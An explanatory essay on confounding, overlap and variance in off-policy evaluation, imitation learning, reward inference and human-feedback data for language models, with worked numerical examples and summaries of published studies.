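We can check this on the log of 1,000 conversations, in which experts had a 90% chance of a technical answer and novices a 10% chance. Suppose a new policy always writes technical answers for experts and plain ones for novices. The ratio is 1/0.9 for answers the new policy would also give and zero for the rest. The experts' 360 approvals of technical answers then count as 400, and the novices' 270 approvals of plain answers count as 300. The total is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, which is the new policy's true approval rate.

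Importance weighting is biased unless the weights use the old policy's actual probabilities (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). If the log omits expertise, every technical answer seems to have had a 50% chance. An analyst estimating approval if everyone got technical answers would then give each one a weight of 2, which turns 370 approvals into 740 and gives the confounded 74% again. If the software had stored the actual probability of each answer, the weights would be 1/0.9 and 10, and the estimate would be 50% even without the expertise column. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store these probabilities for every token when they train language models, because recomputing them later may give different numbers.

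Importance weighting gets expensive for long texts, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability just 2% higher, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.02^500, or about 20,000. A single answer like this could swamp the rest of the log. Zhang and colleagues show that if the token ratios vary independently, the variance of their product is

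(1 + δ)^H − 1

where H is the number of tokens and δ is the variance of a single ratio. With δ = 0.02, which means that ratios typically miss 1 by about 14%, and 500 tokens, the variance is again about 20,000. The company would need roughly 20,000 logged answers to learn as much as from one fresh answer by the new model.

This is a variance problem, not confounding. The estimate is still centred on the right value and more data would bring it closer, but would not correct the confounded 74%.

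Developers usually accept some bias to avoid the variance. A common compromise weights each token only by its own ratio. Hu and colleagues explain that this corrects the choice of each token but not the text before it, which still comes from the old policy. The remaining error grows as the two policies drift apart over the whole text, so Hu and colleagues discard an answer if its average drift passes a threshold. Even token-level weighting can lose information quickly. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that by step 11 of training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the weighted tokens carried less information than half as many equally weighted tokens would have.

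### Doubly robust estimation

Shpitser did grant that thinking causally about classical reinforcement learning is very useful for doing inference more efficiently. Doubly robust estimators are probably the clearest example. They combine importance weights with a prediction, g, of the reward each answer would get, which might come from another language model acting as a judge:

V(new) ≈ average of g over the new policy's answers + average of (new / old) × (R − g) over the logged answers

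Suppose the judge correctly predicts that 80% of experts approve of technical answers, but predicts 40% for novices when the truth is 20%. The first term then estimates that 60% of users would approve if everybody got technical answers. Of the 50 novices in the log who got technical answers, the judge predicted that 20 would approve, but only 10 did. Each has a weight of 10, so the shortfall counts as 100 approvals out of 1,000, and the estimate drops to the correct 50%. If instead the judge's predictions are right and the recorded probabilities are wrong, the errors R − g average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because either the predictions or the probabilities can be wrong as long as the other is right.

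It is also more efficient, because the large weights multiply only the judge's errors instead of whole rewards. With an accurate judge, the variance in this example is 18% lower than with plain importance weighting, so about 820 conversations would give the same precision as 1,000 with plain weighting.

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces doubly robust estimation from statistics, through one-step decision problems, to reinforcement learning. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced the method to reinforcement learning and proved that in some settings the estimator's variance reaches the theoretical minimum. The reduction in variance extends to learners that use only their own fresh data. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2019) works out how an estimate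 of a new policy's value changes as that policy moves slightly away from the current one. Importance weighting gives the standard policy gradient, and the doubly robust estimator gives a version with less variance.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to human preferences between pairs of answers. The researchers tested it on synthetic preferences between film reviews, where they could calculate the true values. The error was much larger when both the preference model and the assumed old policy were wrong than when at least one was right. They also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. A judge based on GPT-4o preferred its summaries to those of seven rival methods between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. On dialogue, the version that used the Bradley-Terry model did only about as well as a standard method. A known kind of policy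 sampled the answers from the prompt alone, so there was no confounding to remove, and the benefit came from making better use of the data.

The method does not help when the log contains little information about the new model. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) studies how to evaluate a new language model using human ratings of an older model's answers. For long texts, almost every ratio can be close to zero, so the correction vanishes and the judge's errors remain. The paper instead gives more weight to old answers close in meaning to the new model's. This helps if the judge makes similar mistakes on similar answers, which is an additional assumption.

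### Coverage and overlap

Reinforcement learning theorists would say that such a log has poor coverage, and epidemiologists that it has poor overlap. The usual coverage condition sets a limit B on how much likelier any situation s and action a can be under the new policy:

P_new(s, a) / P_old(s, a) ≤ B

*Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) calls this "essentially equivalent" to overlap in both situations and actions.

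When each prompt gets a single answer, both policies face the same prompts, so the ratio reduces to new(y | x) / old(y | x). If the old policy gives every answer at least a 10% chance, the ratio can't exceed 10 for any new policy. The converse also holds. A new policy that always gives answer y has a ratio of 1 / old(y | x), so if the ratio never exceeds 10 for any new policy, the old policy must give y at least a 10% chance. Over several turns, the old policy must also sometimes reach the situations that the new one would reach.

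A numerical limit is stricter than requiring only that something be possible. If the old policy gives an answer once in a billion conversations, overlap technically holds, but a log of a million conversations will probably not contain that answer.

### Where the argument fails

The randomisation argument fails if whoever chose the actions used information that the log lacks. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that research on learning from fixed logs almost always assumes this doesn't happen. For example, a human support agent may respond to a caller's tone of voice, which a transcript omits. The same problem arises with an AI system if it read the user's profile and the developer stored neither the profile nor the probabilities with which the system chose its actions.

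Conversations over several turns also involve a hidden state, such as the user's mood. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are frustrated and open with a complaint. The chatbot apologises to 80% of them and to 20% of the others. Whether or not they get an apology, 40% of frustrated users and 80% of the others end up satisfied. If the log contains only the final turn, 48% of users who got an apology are satisfied, compared with 72% of those who didn't, so apologising seems to lower satisfaction by 24 percentage points even though it has no effect.

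A log of the whole conversation would fix this, because the chatbot had no information besides the messages. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states the general condition. Anything other than the recorded history that influences the choice of action must be independent of how the world would respond. When estimating the effect of an early answer, the developer must also include its influence on the user's later messages rather than hold those messages fixed.

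Randomising individual users doesn't measure the effect of a policy applied to everyone if the answer one user gets affects another user's outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 interviews, and a chatbot polishes the cover letters of 100 applicants chosen at random. If polishing doubles an applicant's chances, about 18% of the chosen applicants get an interview, compared with 9% of the rest. This comparison is correct for a single applicant deciding whether to use the chatbot. But if everyone uses it, there are still only 100 interviews, and everyone's chance is 10%. An applicant's chance with a polished letter has no single value, because it depends on what the others receive. A policy gradient computed applicant by applicant would keep reinforcing polish even though it gains the applicants nothing as a group. To detect this, the company would have to randomise whole vacancies, polishing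 every letter for some and none for others.

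## Can what a demonstrator wants or knows act as a confounder?

Many AI systems learn by copying people, which researchers call imitation learning. Engineers train driving programs on recordings of human drivers, and language models on text that people wrote. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation, then lets the model act on its predictions. Confounding is rarely a problem for a reinforcement learner because it chooses its own actions, but an imitator starts from actions that someone else chose, perhaps for reasons that the recordings omit.

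A confounder has to influence both the action and the outcome. The proposer who was discussing causality with Shpitser suggested that preferences can act as a confounder in value learning, the attempt to infer what people want, because nobody can observe them. Being unobservable isn't enough to make preferences a confounder.

Suppose a barista serves tea to half of a café's customers and coffee to the other half, and everybody likes their drink. The log contains only the drinks and the customers' reactions. It omits the barista's preference for blue cups, but this is harmless because the preference affects which cup customers get and not whether they like their drink. The log also omits the customers' tastes, but the barista knows them, so they influence both which drink each customer gets and whether the customer likes it. A machine that copies the log will serve tea to a random half of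 the customers, and only half of all customers will like what they get.

A demonstrator's wants can also act as a confounder. If customers pour their own drinks, their tastes determine both what they choose and how much they enjoy it, so the enjoyment logged for tea is higher than it would be if the café served nothing else. With a single customer whose taste never changes, there is no confounding, because a constant can't create an association. If the goal is to learn what a customer prefers, the preference is the estimand, and the problem is instead to infer a hidden cause from its effects.

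### When copying an expert works

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022), which the proposer cited, shows when an imitator can match an expert who sees more than it does. In the paper's main example, drones film cars on a motorway. The recordings contain speeds and positions (Z) but not the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver uses to decide whether to accelerate (X).

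In a toy version, every variable is 0 or 1, and Z and L are independent fair coin flips. The right action is 1 when Z and L match and 0 when they differ. The driver sees both, so he always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. In the recordings, however, the driver chooses each action half the time whatever Z is. A perfect copy of that behaviour chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. More recordings would help the copy match the even split more closely, but they would not raise its average reward.

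Copying works if the learner sees everything the driver used. It also works if the tail light influences the driver but has no effect on the reward except through the driver's action. In general, a causal diagram guarantees successful imitation if and only if there is some set Z of recorded variables such that, once we know Z, the expert's reasons for acting have no other connection with the reward. The imitator then copies P(x | z), and its rewards have the distribution

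P(y | do(policy)) = Σ P(z) Σ P(x | z) × P(y | x, z) = P(y)

The condition lets P(y | x, z) replace P(y | do(x), z), and the rest of the calculation is ordinary averaging. The imitator can match the expert's score without anyone recording the reward or knowing the score.

Adding an input can break the condition. In another version of the motorway example, the recordings also show whether the car on the left is braking. That car responds to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. If it brakes in good weather, the tail light was probably the reason. So among cases where it brakes, the driver's action is correlated with the weather, and therefore with the reward, apart from any effect the action has. In Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's simulation, an imitator that ignored the left-hand car reproduced the expert's rewards almost exactly, with a total difference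 in probabilities of 0.002. The difference was 0.29 for an imitator that used every input.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested the same idea in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, using simulated robots that have to cross a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. After the wind changed, four standard imitation methods never got a four-legged robot to the goal in either of its two mazes. The best versions that ignored the compass succeeded 91% of the time in the medium maze and 59% in the large one, slightly more often than the expert. When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, both kinds of imitator did about equally well, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

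They also prove that reweighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, can't help here. In a small example, following the compass matches the expert's most frequent action for every combination of readings, so giving some combinations more weight doesn't change which action the imitator picks. After the wind picks up, the compass-follower succeeds 40% of the time, the expert 58%, and a policy that ignores the compass and always takes the sheltered route 75%.

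This is confounding in the strict sense, and causal analysis finds a remedy that reweighting misses. But the remedy is to leave out one sensor, which an engineer who distrusted the compass could do without any theory. The method identified that sensor from a correct causal diagram, which the researchers could supply because they had built the confounding into the tasks. Developers who train on recordings of real drivers don't have such a diagram.

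Some confounders are hidden from the expert as well as the imitator. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) handle both kinds by using earlier parts of each recording as instruments. An instrument is a variable that affects what the imitator sees but is unrelated to the hidden noise. The method needs assumptions about how long the noise lasts, because persistent noise would also affect the earlier parts.

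### More information, worse driving

Causal confusion, the best-known failure of imitation learning with a causal name, is probably not a case of confounding by what the demonstrator wants or knows. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. An identical program that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians, and drives well.

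Suppose a recording has 100,000 frames and the driver stops 100 times, for 50 frames each. The light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 200 errors and is 99.8% accurate. On the road, a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking.

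De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the imitator's input. In Pong, the imitator with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played. They also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment. With the car's past positions as extra input, the program predicted human driving better, but it covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 without them, and had about twice as many collisions.

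They call the previous state and action a confounder because these influence both the light and what the driver does next. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that the imitator in these experiments can see all the relevant variables. Behaviour cloning would recover the expert's rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to fit that data.

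The objection seems right to me as a matter of statistics, and the braking example supports it. In the 200 frames where predictions based on the light and on the pedestrian differ, the driver's action always matches the one based on the pedestrian.

A researcher who switched the light on and off at random would learn only what those frames already show. The imitator goes wrong because 200 frames barely affect its training score, and because its own mistakes then change what it sees. Spencer and colleagues describe this as covariate shift driven by feedback. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, one early error can lead it into unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive, so its total errors over T steps can grow with T²ε instead of Tε. They accept that a truly hidden cause would spoil imitation even with unlimited data. The motorway with the missing tail light is such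 a case.

Both sides propose remedies that need more than the original recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs masked, then find the best subset by trying several in the environment or by asking the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. In DAgger, the standard alternative, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches. De Haan and colleagues report needing far fewer questions than DAgger, so their causal framing did help in practice, by guiding which questions to ask. Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to predict which situations the learner will reach, and reweight the recordings to match. This works only if the expert sometimes visited the same situations, which is the overlap condition again.

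The dispute over the name has not led to a general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving programs that stay stopped because they were stopped a moment ago, and robots that base their actions on the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix or expensive expert help. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that reward models trained on comparisons can fail in a similar way.

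### Treating one's own guess as evidence

An expert's hidden knowledge can also mislead a model that has learned to predict the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include how the expert knew.

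The model correctly learns from the records that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model acts, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then predicts what it will find. In its training data, box 1 always contained the prize when it was chosen, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is 50%, because a random choice doesn't depend on where the prize is.

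Write θ for the box with the prize, a for the choice and o for what is inside. After watching an expert, the model should update with

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

After making the choice itself, it should drop the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues call the error a delusion. The location of the prize is a genuine confounder, since it influences both the expert's choice and the result. The imitator on the motorway acted badly because it lacked the driver's information, but here the model can do no better than pick a box at random, and its error is in what it infers afterwards.

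Over several rounds, wrong conclusions do lead to bad actions. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by playing machine 3 and wins nothing. Correct updating lowers the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 8%. A model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it raises the probability to 33%, twice the figure for any other machine, so it tends to play machine 3 again. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs with this error, and came to favour the best one in all three runs without it.

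The remedy depends on what data the developer can get. If an expert who knows the answer is available during training, the model can make its own choices while the expert says what the right choice would have been. Recordings of the expert are not enough on their own, even if they contain every possible sequence of events, unless the developer adds assumptions about what the expert knew. Reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because a model that opens boxes itself and trains on the results finds the prize half the time and learns to predict a 50% chance of finding it.

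### Facts a language model does not know

Language models first learn from text by people who often knew things that the text doesn't explain. Someone who writes "she was born in Lyon" has usually checked, but a model that guesses the same words may continue as if they were reliable. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the conversation already reveals the hidden information, and large when the conversation is ambiguous.

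Recent experiments test a related idea, that training a model to imitate answers containing facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the training answers for a small model, Qwen 3 4B, into separate claims. They counted a claim as known if the untrained model could recall it when they asked in several ways. They then trained versions of the model on the same prompts with different shares of known claims, and asked each version for biographies of 500 people:

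| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39% |

The training data for all three versions contained the same number of refusals, so the difference in results came from the content of the other answers. This fits the idea that imitating better-informed writers teaches a model to answer even when it lacks the information. However, much of the improvement came from saying less, and reducing the share of known claims from half to none changed little. The answers with only known claims also contained more claims on average, which the experiment did not control for.

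In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) point to a different mechanism. They measured how often a model, after training, makes mistakes about facts it knew before. When they trained a small model on a mixture of known and new facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they trained it on known facts only, its accuracy stayed near 96%.

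If the model had merely learned to guess, the subject of the new facts should not matter. To test this, the researchers taught it the countries of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by 10 points when the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled real ones, and by 2 points when they were random codes. With a million invented places, the drops were 39 points and at most 4. The new facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar names, an effect that does not depend on what a demonstrator knew.

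The two results are compatible, because forgetting a known fact is different from guessing at an unknown one. Neither experiment tests the delusion directly. Researchers could do so by comparing a model's confidence after it has written a guess with its confidence after it reads the same words from a reliable source. If the model had learned the distinction, only reading the reliable source should raise its confidence. Becker and colleagues tested the remedy that the motorway example would suggest, which is to make sure that the demonstrator uses only information the learner also has.

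### Inferring what people want

So far the learner has tried to act like the demonstrator. A learner can instead try to infer the demonstrator's reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person values it, so that it can pursue the same goals in new situations or by better means.

Steinhardt gives the example of a model that infers how much shoppers value different drinks from what they buy. People like cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. If something else in the data goes with temperature, the model may credit that instead. Suppose a shop usually charges £3 for a cold drink on warm days and £2 on cool ones:

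| | Share choosing a cold drink at £2 | Share choosing a cold drink at £3 | Days at £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm days | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Cool days | 30% | 20% | 10% |

If half of all days are warm, 65% of shoppers choose a cold drink when it costs £3 and only 35% when it costs £2. The higher price puts off 10% of shoppers, but it appears to increase demand because temperature confounds its effect, as expertise did in the chatbot log. The same remedies work here.

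The omitted variable causes errors even if it is uncorrelated with the model's inputs. Suppose a shopper chooses a cold drink 90% of the time on warm days and 10% of the time on cool ones. Over the year the choices split evenly, so a model that omits temperature shows no preference for or against cold drinks. This isn't confounding, and the model will forecast next year's total sales correctly if the weather is similar. But it will be wrong about sales during a heatwave and about the shopper's preference on any given day.

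Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred reward function by whether it predicts behaviour in many different circumstances, including ones created deliberately. To pass this test, the function would have to be right in every part that could affect an action. That would deal with the drinks example, but it would leave undetermined any parts that affect no action.

### Values and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how much that leaves open in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a person's values into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer who wants to recover R sees at most the resulting policy, π = p(R), and different pairs of p and R can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers can have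 the same sum.

Suppose somebody always takes cake when offered cake or fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| What the person values | How the person chooses | What a helpful machine should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Always picks the better option | Cake |
| Fruit | Always picks the worse option | Fruit |
| Neither | Acts from habit, whatever the values | It makes no difference |

The same construction works for any behaviour. One can define a reward for doing exactly what the person does and pair it with a perfectly rational planner. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it gives the same behaviour.

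Most people would reject the second explanation as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. Any explanation that generates the behaviour must be at least about as complex as the behaviour itself. The explanations in the table need only a description of the behaviour plus a short fixed rule, so they are almost as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account, with particular values and human biases, is likely to be more complicated.

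Experiments can settle some questions about values. If a commuter always takes a road that is both the shortest and the prettiest, closing it and offering a short ugly road and a long pretty one will show which feature matters more. But the policy π already describes what the person would do in every situation, including any that an experimenter could create. All three explanations of the cake-eater therefore predict the same result for every experiment on behaviour. Asking the person doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour. Somebody who says "I wish I had taken the fruit" might be reporting a mistake, or might just have a habit of saying so.

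This is underdetermination without confounding. Randomising the choices on offer would remove every hidden influence on which choices people face, but it would leave their values as uncertain as before. That uncertainty matters when a machine uses the inferred values to act on someone's behalf. It doesn't matter for predicting what people do, because all the explanations imply the same behaviour.

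Progress therefore requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to values. A common one is that people choose better options more often, but make random mistakes:

P(cake) = sigmoid(β × (R(cake) − R(fruit)))

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses. If they take cake over fruit 88% of the time, β times the difference in reward is 2. With β = 1 they value cake 2 points more than fruit, with β = 0.5 they value it 4 points more, and with β = −1 they value it 2 points less. Assuming β is positive rules out people who systematically choose what they like least. Assuming β is the same for every choice lets us compare different choices. If the same person takes fruit over nothing 73% of the time, the gap in reward between fruit and nothing is half as large as the gap between cake and fruit.

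Data can sometimes show that such a model is wrong. This one implies that the person would take cake over nothing about 95% of the time, which an experimenter could check. If the true figure were 70%, though, the experimenter would still have to decide whether the person's values depend on the other options or the person is unusually impulsive about cake. An editor's note to Steinhardt's post recommends building in a specific model of human biases and improving it as failures are found. That is probably better than assuming perfect rationality, but somebody has to judge which of the person's choices count as failures, and that judgement can't be made from the choices alone.

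## Where does confounding enter human feedback data?

A developer can pay people to judge texts it assigns them, ask users to rate the answers they receive, or infer approval from clicks and copied text. In each case, whether the feedback is confounded depends on what determined who read which text.

### Raters who are assigned their texts

Confounding can enter human feedback data when people choose what to read, because their tastes affect both what they choose and how they rate it. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, give the example of hate speech: people who use it are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly. Suppose such people make up 10% of a forum and like 90% of the hateful comments they read, while everyone else likes 5%. If they account for half of the readers of those comments, the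 recorded approval rate will be 47.5%. If everyone on the forum read the comments, it would be 13.5%.

Crowdsourcing platforms can avoid confounding by assigning texts to annotators at random. Lin and colleagues point out that a dataset collected this way is a randomised experiment, because nothing about the annotator influences which text appears. Their estimand is the average response if a random person read a random text by the language model. Importance weighting recovers this average from the experiment, using the probability of assigning each text instead of its probability under an older policy. The paper's title is right about the estimand, which is the effect of changing what people read, but the data that Lin and colleagues recommend contain no confounding for causal methods to remove.

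Overlap is harder to satisfy. If each annotator reads one of 10,000 comments at random, a given annotator has a 1/10,000 chance of reading any particular comment and no chance of reading a text outside the collection. A language model nearly always writes text outside the collection. Lin and colleagues think overlap is unlikely to matter in practice, because developers often train the model on similar texts first. But generalizing from rated comments to new ones still assumes that similar texts get similar ratings, which random assignment does not guarantee.

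Assigning texts to readers at random also doesn't randomise the features of those texts. One of the paper's datasets randomises both. It measures how far people think the United States should support Hong Kong's democracy protesters after reading a short text, and each text combines two or three themes chosen at random from seven, such as bravery or mistreatment. An analyst can estimate the effect of mentioning bravery directly from this data. In ordinary comments and chatbot answers, features aren't combined at random, so a reward model can come to favour long answers even when no reader chose what to read.

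### Users who write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out when recorded choices reveal the choices people would make. Write L(x, a, b) = 1 if a person would prefer answer a to answer b after prompt x, whether or not they ever see that pair. Their framework borrows three assumptions from the study of treatment effects:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make for the pair they actually read. This could fail if people favour whichever answer is on the left and the log ignores the order.
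- No unmeasured confounding: the prompt and pair that a person gets are unrelated to that person's potential choices.
- Positivity: there is overlap for both prompts and pairs of answers.

Their first proposition is that the data then identify people's average potential choices. The argument takes two steps:

P(L(x, a, b) = 1) = P(L(x, a, b) = 1 | x, a, b) = P(L = 1 | x, a, b)

The first equality holds because the people who got this prompt and pair are no different, on average, from everyone else. The second holds by consistency. Overlap ensures that the last quantity exists. In practice, the same pair of texts rarely comes up twice, so overlap has to hold for the features of the texts that people respond to.

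The assumption about confounding is plausible if the developer draws prompts at random from a list and gives them to raters. It fails if users write their own prompts and then rate the answers, because a user's goal influences both what they type and which answer they prefer.

The damage this does depends on what the developer wants to change. A chatbot's developer normally controls the answer, while the user writes the prompt. If the chatbot samples both answers from the prompt alone, the sampling acts as randomisation, so the logged preference between the answers is correct for the kind of people who type that prompt. The developer needs this preference, and it stays correct as long as the same kind of people keep typing the prompt.

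Confounding enters human feedback data when something that affects users' preferences also affects their prompts. For example, a coding assistant might have 500 students and 500 professionals as users. Students phrase their questions vaguely 80% of the time and tersely 20%, and professionals do the reverse. However they phrase the question, 90% of students and 20% of professionals prefer an explanation to bare code. In the log, users prefer the explanation in 76% of comparisons after vague questions and 34% after terse ones. An assistant that explains after vague questions and gives code after terse ones will give 71% of users the answer they prefer.

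The company then adds a tool that rewrites every question tersely before the assistant sees it. This is an intervention on the prompt, do(x), so the wording the assistant sees no longer indicates what the user wants. The reward model still predicts that only 34% of people who ask a terse question want an explanation, so the assistant gives everyone bare code, which 45% of users prefer. Explaining to everyone would have satisfied 55%.

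A user's aims can also distort the comparison of answers to a single prompt if the assistant has information that the log lacks. For example, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations might give technical answers to experts more often than to novices.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Some of its raters chose the more helpful of two answers, and others chose the less harmful one. The first group mostly asked for ordinary help, while the second tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a rater's objective is closely correlated with the type of prompt.

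The experiment varies the link between prompt type and the rater's objective through a parameter, ρ, which is the share of training prompts that match the objective. At ρ = 1, the training data contain only requests for help judged for helpfulness and provocative prompts judged for harmlessness. At lower values, they also include mismatched cases, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. The human data don't include both judgements of the same pair, so the labels for swapped objectives are synthetic.

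The study compares three architectures, all of which receive the objective. The first is a plain reward model that takes the objective as an extra input. The second has shared layers and a separate output for each objective. The third adds an adversary trained to predict the objective from the shared layers, which are trained to make that prediction harder. Researchers who estimate treatment effects use similar designs to make treated and untreated groups comparable.

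At ρ = 1, accuracy on mismatched cases was just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. At lower values of ρ, the models were more accurate on these cases, and the designs inspired by causal inference outperformed the plain one.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the failure at ρ = 1 to a lack of overlap, so the result should not be read as a measure of the harm that confounding does. The models receive the rater's objective as an input, so it is not a hidden confounder. Among raters with the same objective, the experiment contains no other variable that influences both the prompt and the choice. The models failed because the training data included no cases in which the prompt and the objective were mismatched. Without such cases, a reward model that uses the stated objective and one that guesses the objective from the prompt make identical predictions on all of the training data.

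At ρ = 0.9 there is overlap, and the objective is still an input, so unlimited data would identify the right answer for every combination. Any remaining errors come from having few mismatched cases to learn from. If half of the cases in deployment are mismatched, a developer could give each mismatched training case a weight of 5 and each matched one a weight of about 0.56, or collect more mismatched cases. The adversarial design may well make better use of a small number of mismatched cases, but this improves efficiency, as doubly robust estimation does.

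To see what confounding would add, suppose the data don't record whether each rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. One prompt asks how to pick a lock, and raters choose between full instructions and a refusal. Among helpfulness raters, 80% prefer the instructions, compared with 10% of harmlessness raters. Across all prompts, the two groups of raters are equal in size.

| Data | Objective recorded | Objective hidden |
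|---|---|---|
| 90% of this prompt's raters judge harmlessness | 45% would prefer the instructions if both groups rated equally | The log shows 17% |
| All of them judge harmlessness | Anywhere from 5% to 55% | The log shows 10% |

Recording the objective, like recording expertise in the chatbot log, solves the problem only where there is overlap. The published experiment belongs in the left-hand column throughout.

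A developer might not want the balanced 45%. If the policy is that harmlessness should decide how the chatbot answers dangerous requests, the right number is 10%, and it is sensible for the objective to depend on the prompt. The link matters when the developer wants to set the objective separately, say by offering security professionals a version of the chatbot that puts helpfulness first. The synthetic labels are also a limitation, because they can show that a model fails to extrapolate but not how real helpfulness raters would judge answers about locks.

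### Disagreement without confounding

Disagreement among raters can cause problems even in a perfect experiment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity, mood or objective, or the day of the week. Their theory assumes that pairs of answers are drawn uniformly at random and that the hidden context is independent of the pair. There is therefore no confounding, and the share of raters who prefer one answer to another is exactly what it would be if everybody had judged that pair.

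What goes wrong happens when training turns these shares into scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to an answer's average chance of beating the others. The reason is visible in the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, for every answer a

Σ sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

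where both sums run over the other answers b. The fitted model has to reproduce each answer's total win rate, and since a higher score always means a higher predicted total, the answers end up ordered by their average win rates.

This order can contradict the majority. Suppose raters compare three answers to the same question, one short, one detailed and one rambling. Of these raters, 60% rank them short, detailed, rambling, and the other 40% rank them detailed, rambling, short. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. The detailed answer wins only 40% against the short one but 100% against the rambling one, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores the detailed answer highest, although most raters prefer the short one. If the developer drops the rambling answer, which is nobody's favourite, the short answer scores highest.

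So the result depends on the data distribution even though randomisation worked. Each pairwise share is correct, but a single score per answer can't represent all the shares, and the mixture of pairs determines which shares the model fits best. Correcting for confounding would change nothing, because raters and pairs are not associated.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like short answers falsely said they preferred the rambling answer to the detailed one, the data would contain wrong labels, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40%, and the short answer would win.

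Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university applications and asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points, the information is worth 3.2 points on average, yet it loses four comparisons out of five. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the information would do slightly more harm than good on average, but every comparison would come out the same way. This is underdetermination under the test for alignment problems, because the paper proves that when context such as income is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons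 alone, even with unlimited data.

The reward model still ranks answers by average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree about some answers much more than others.

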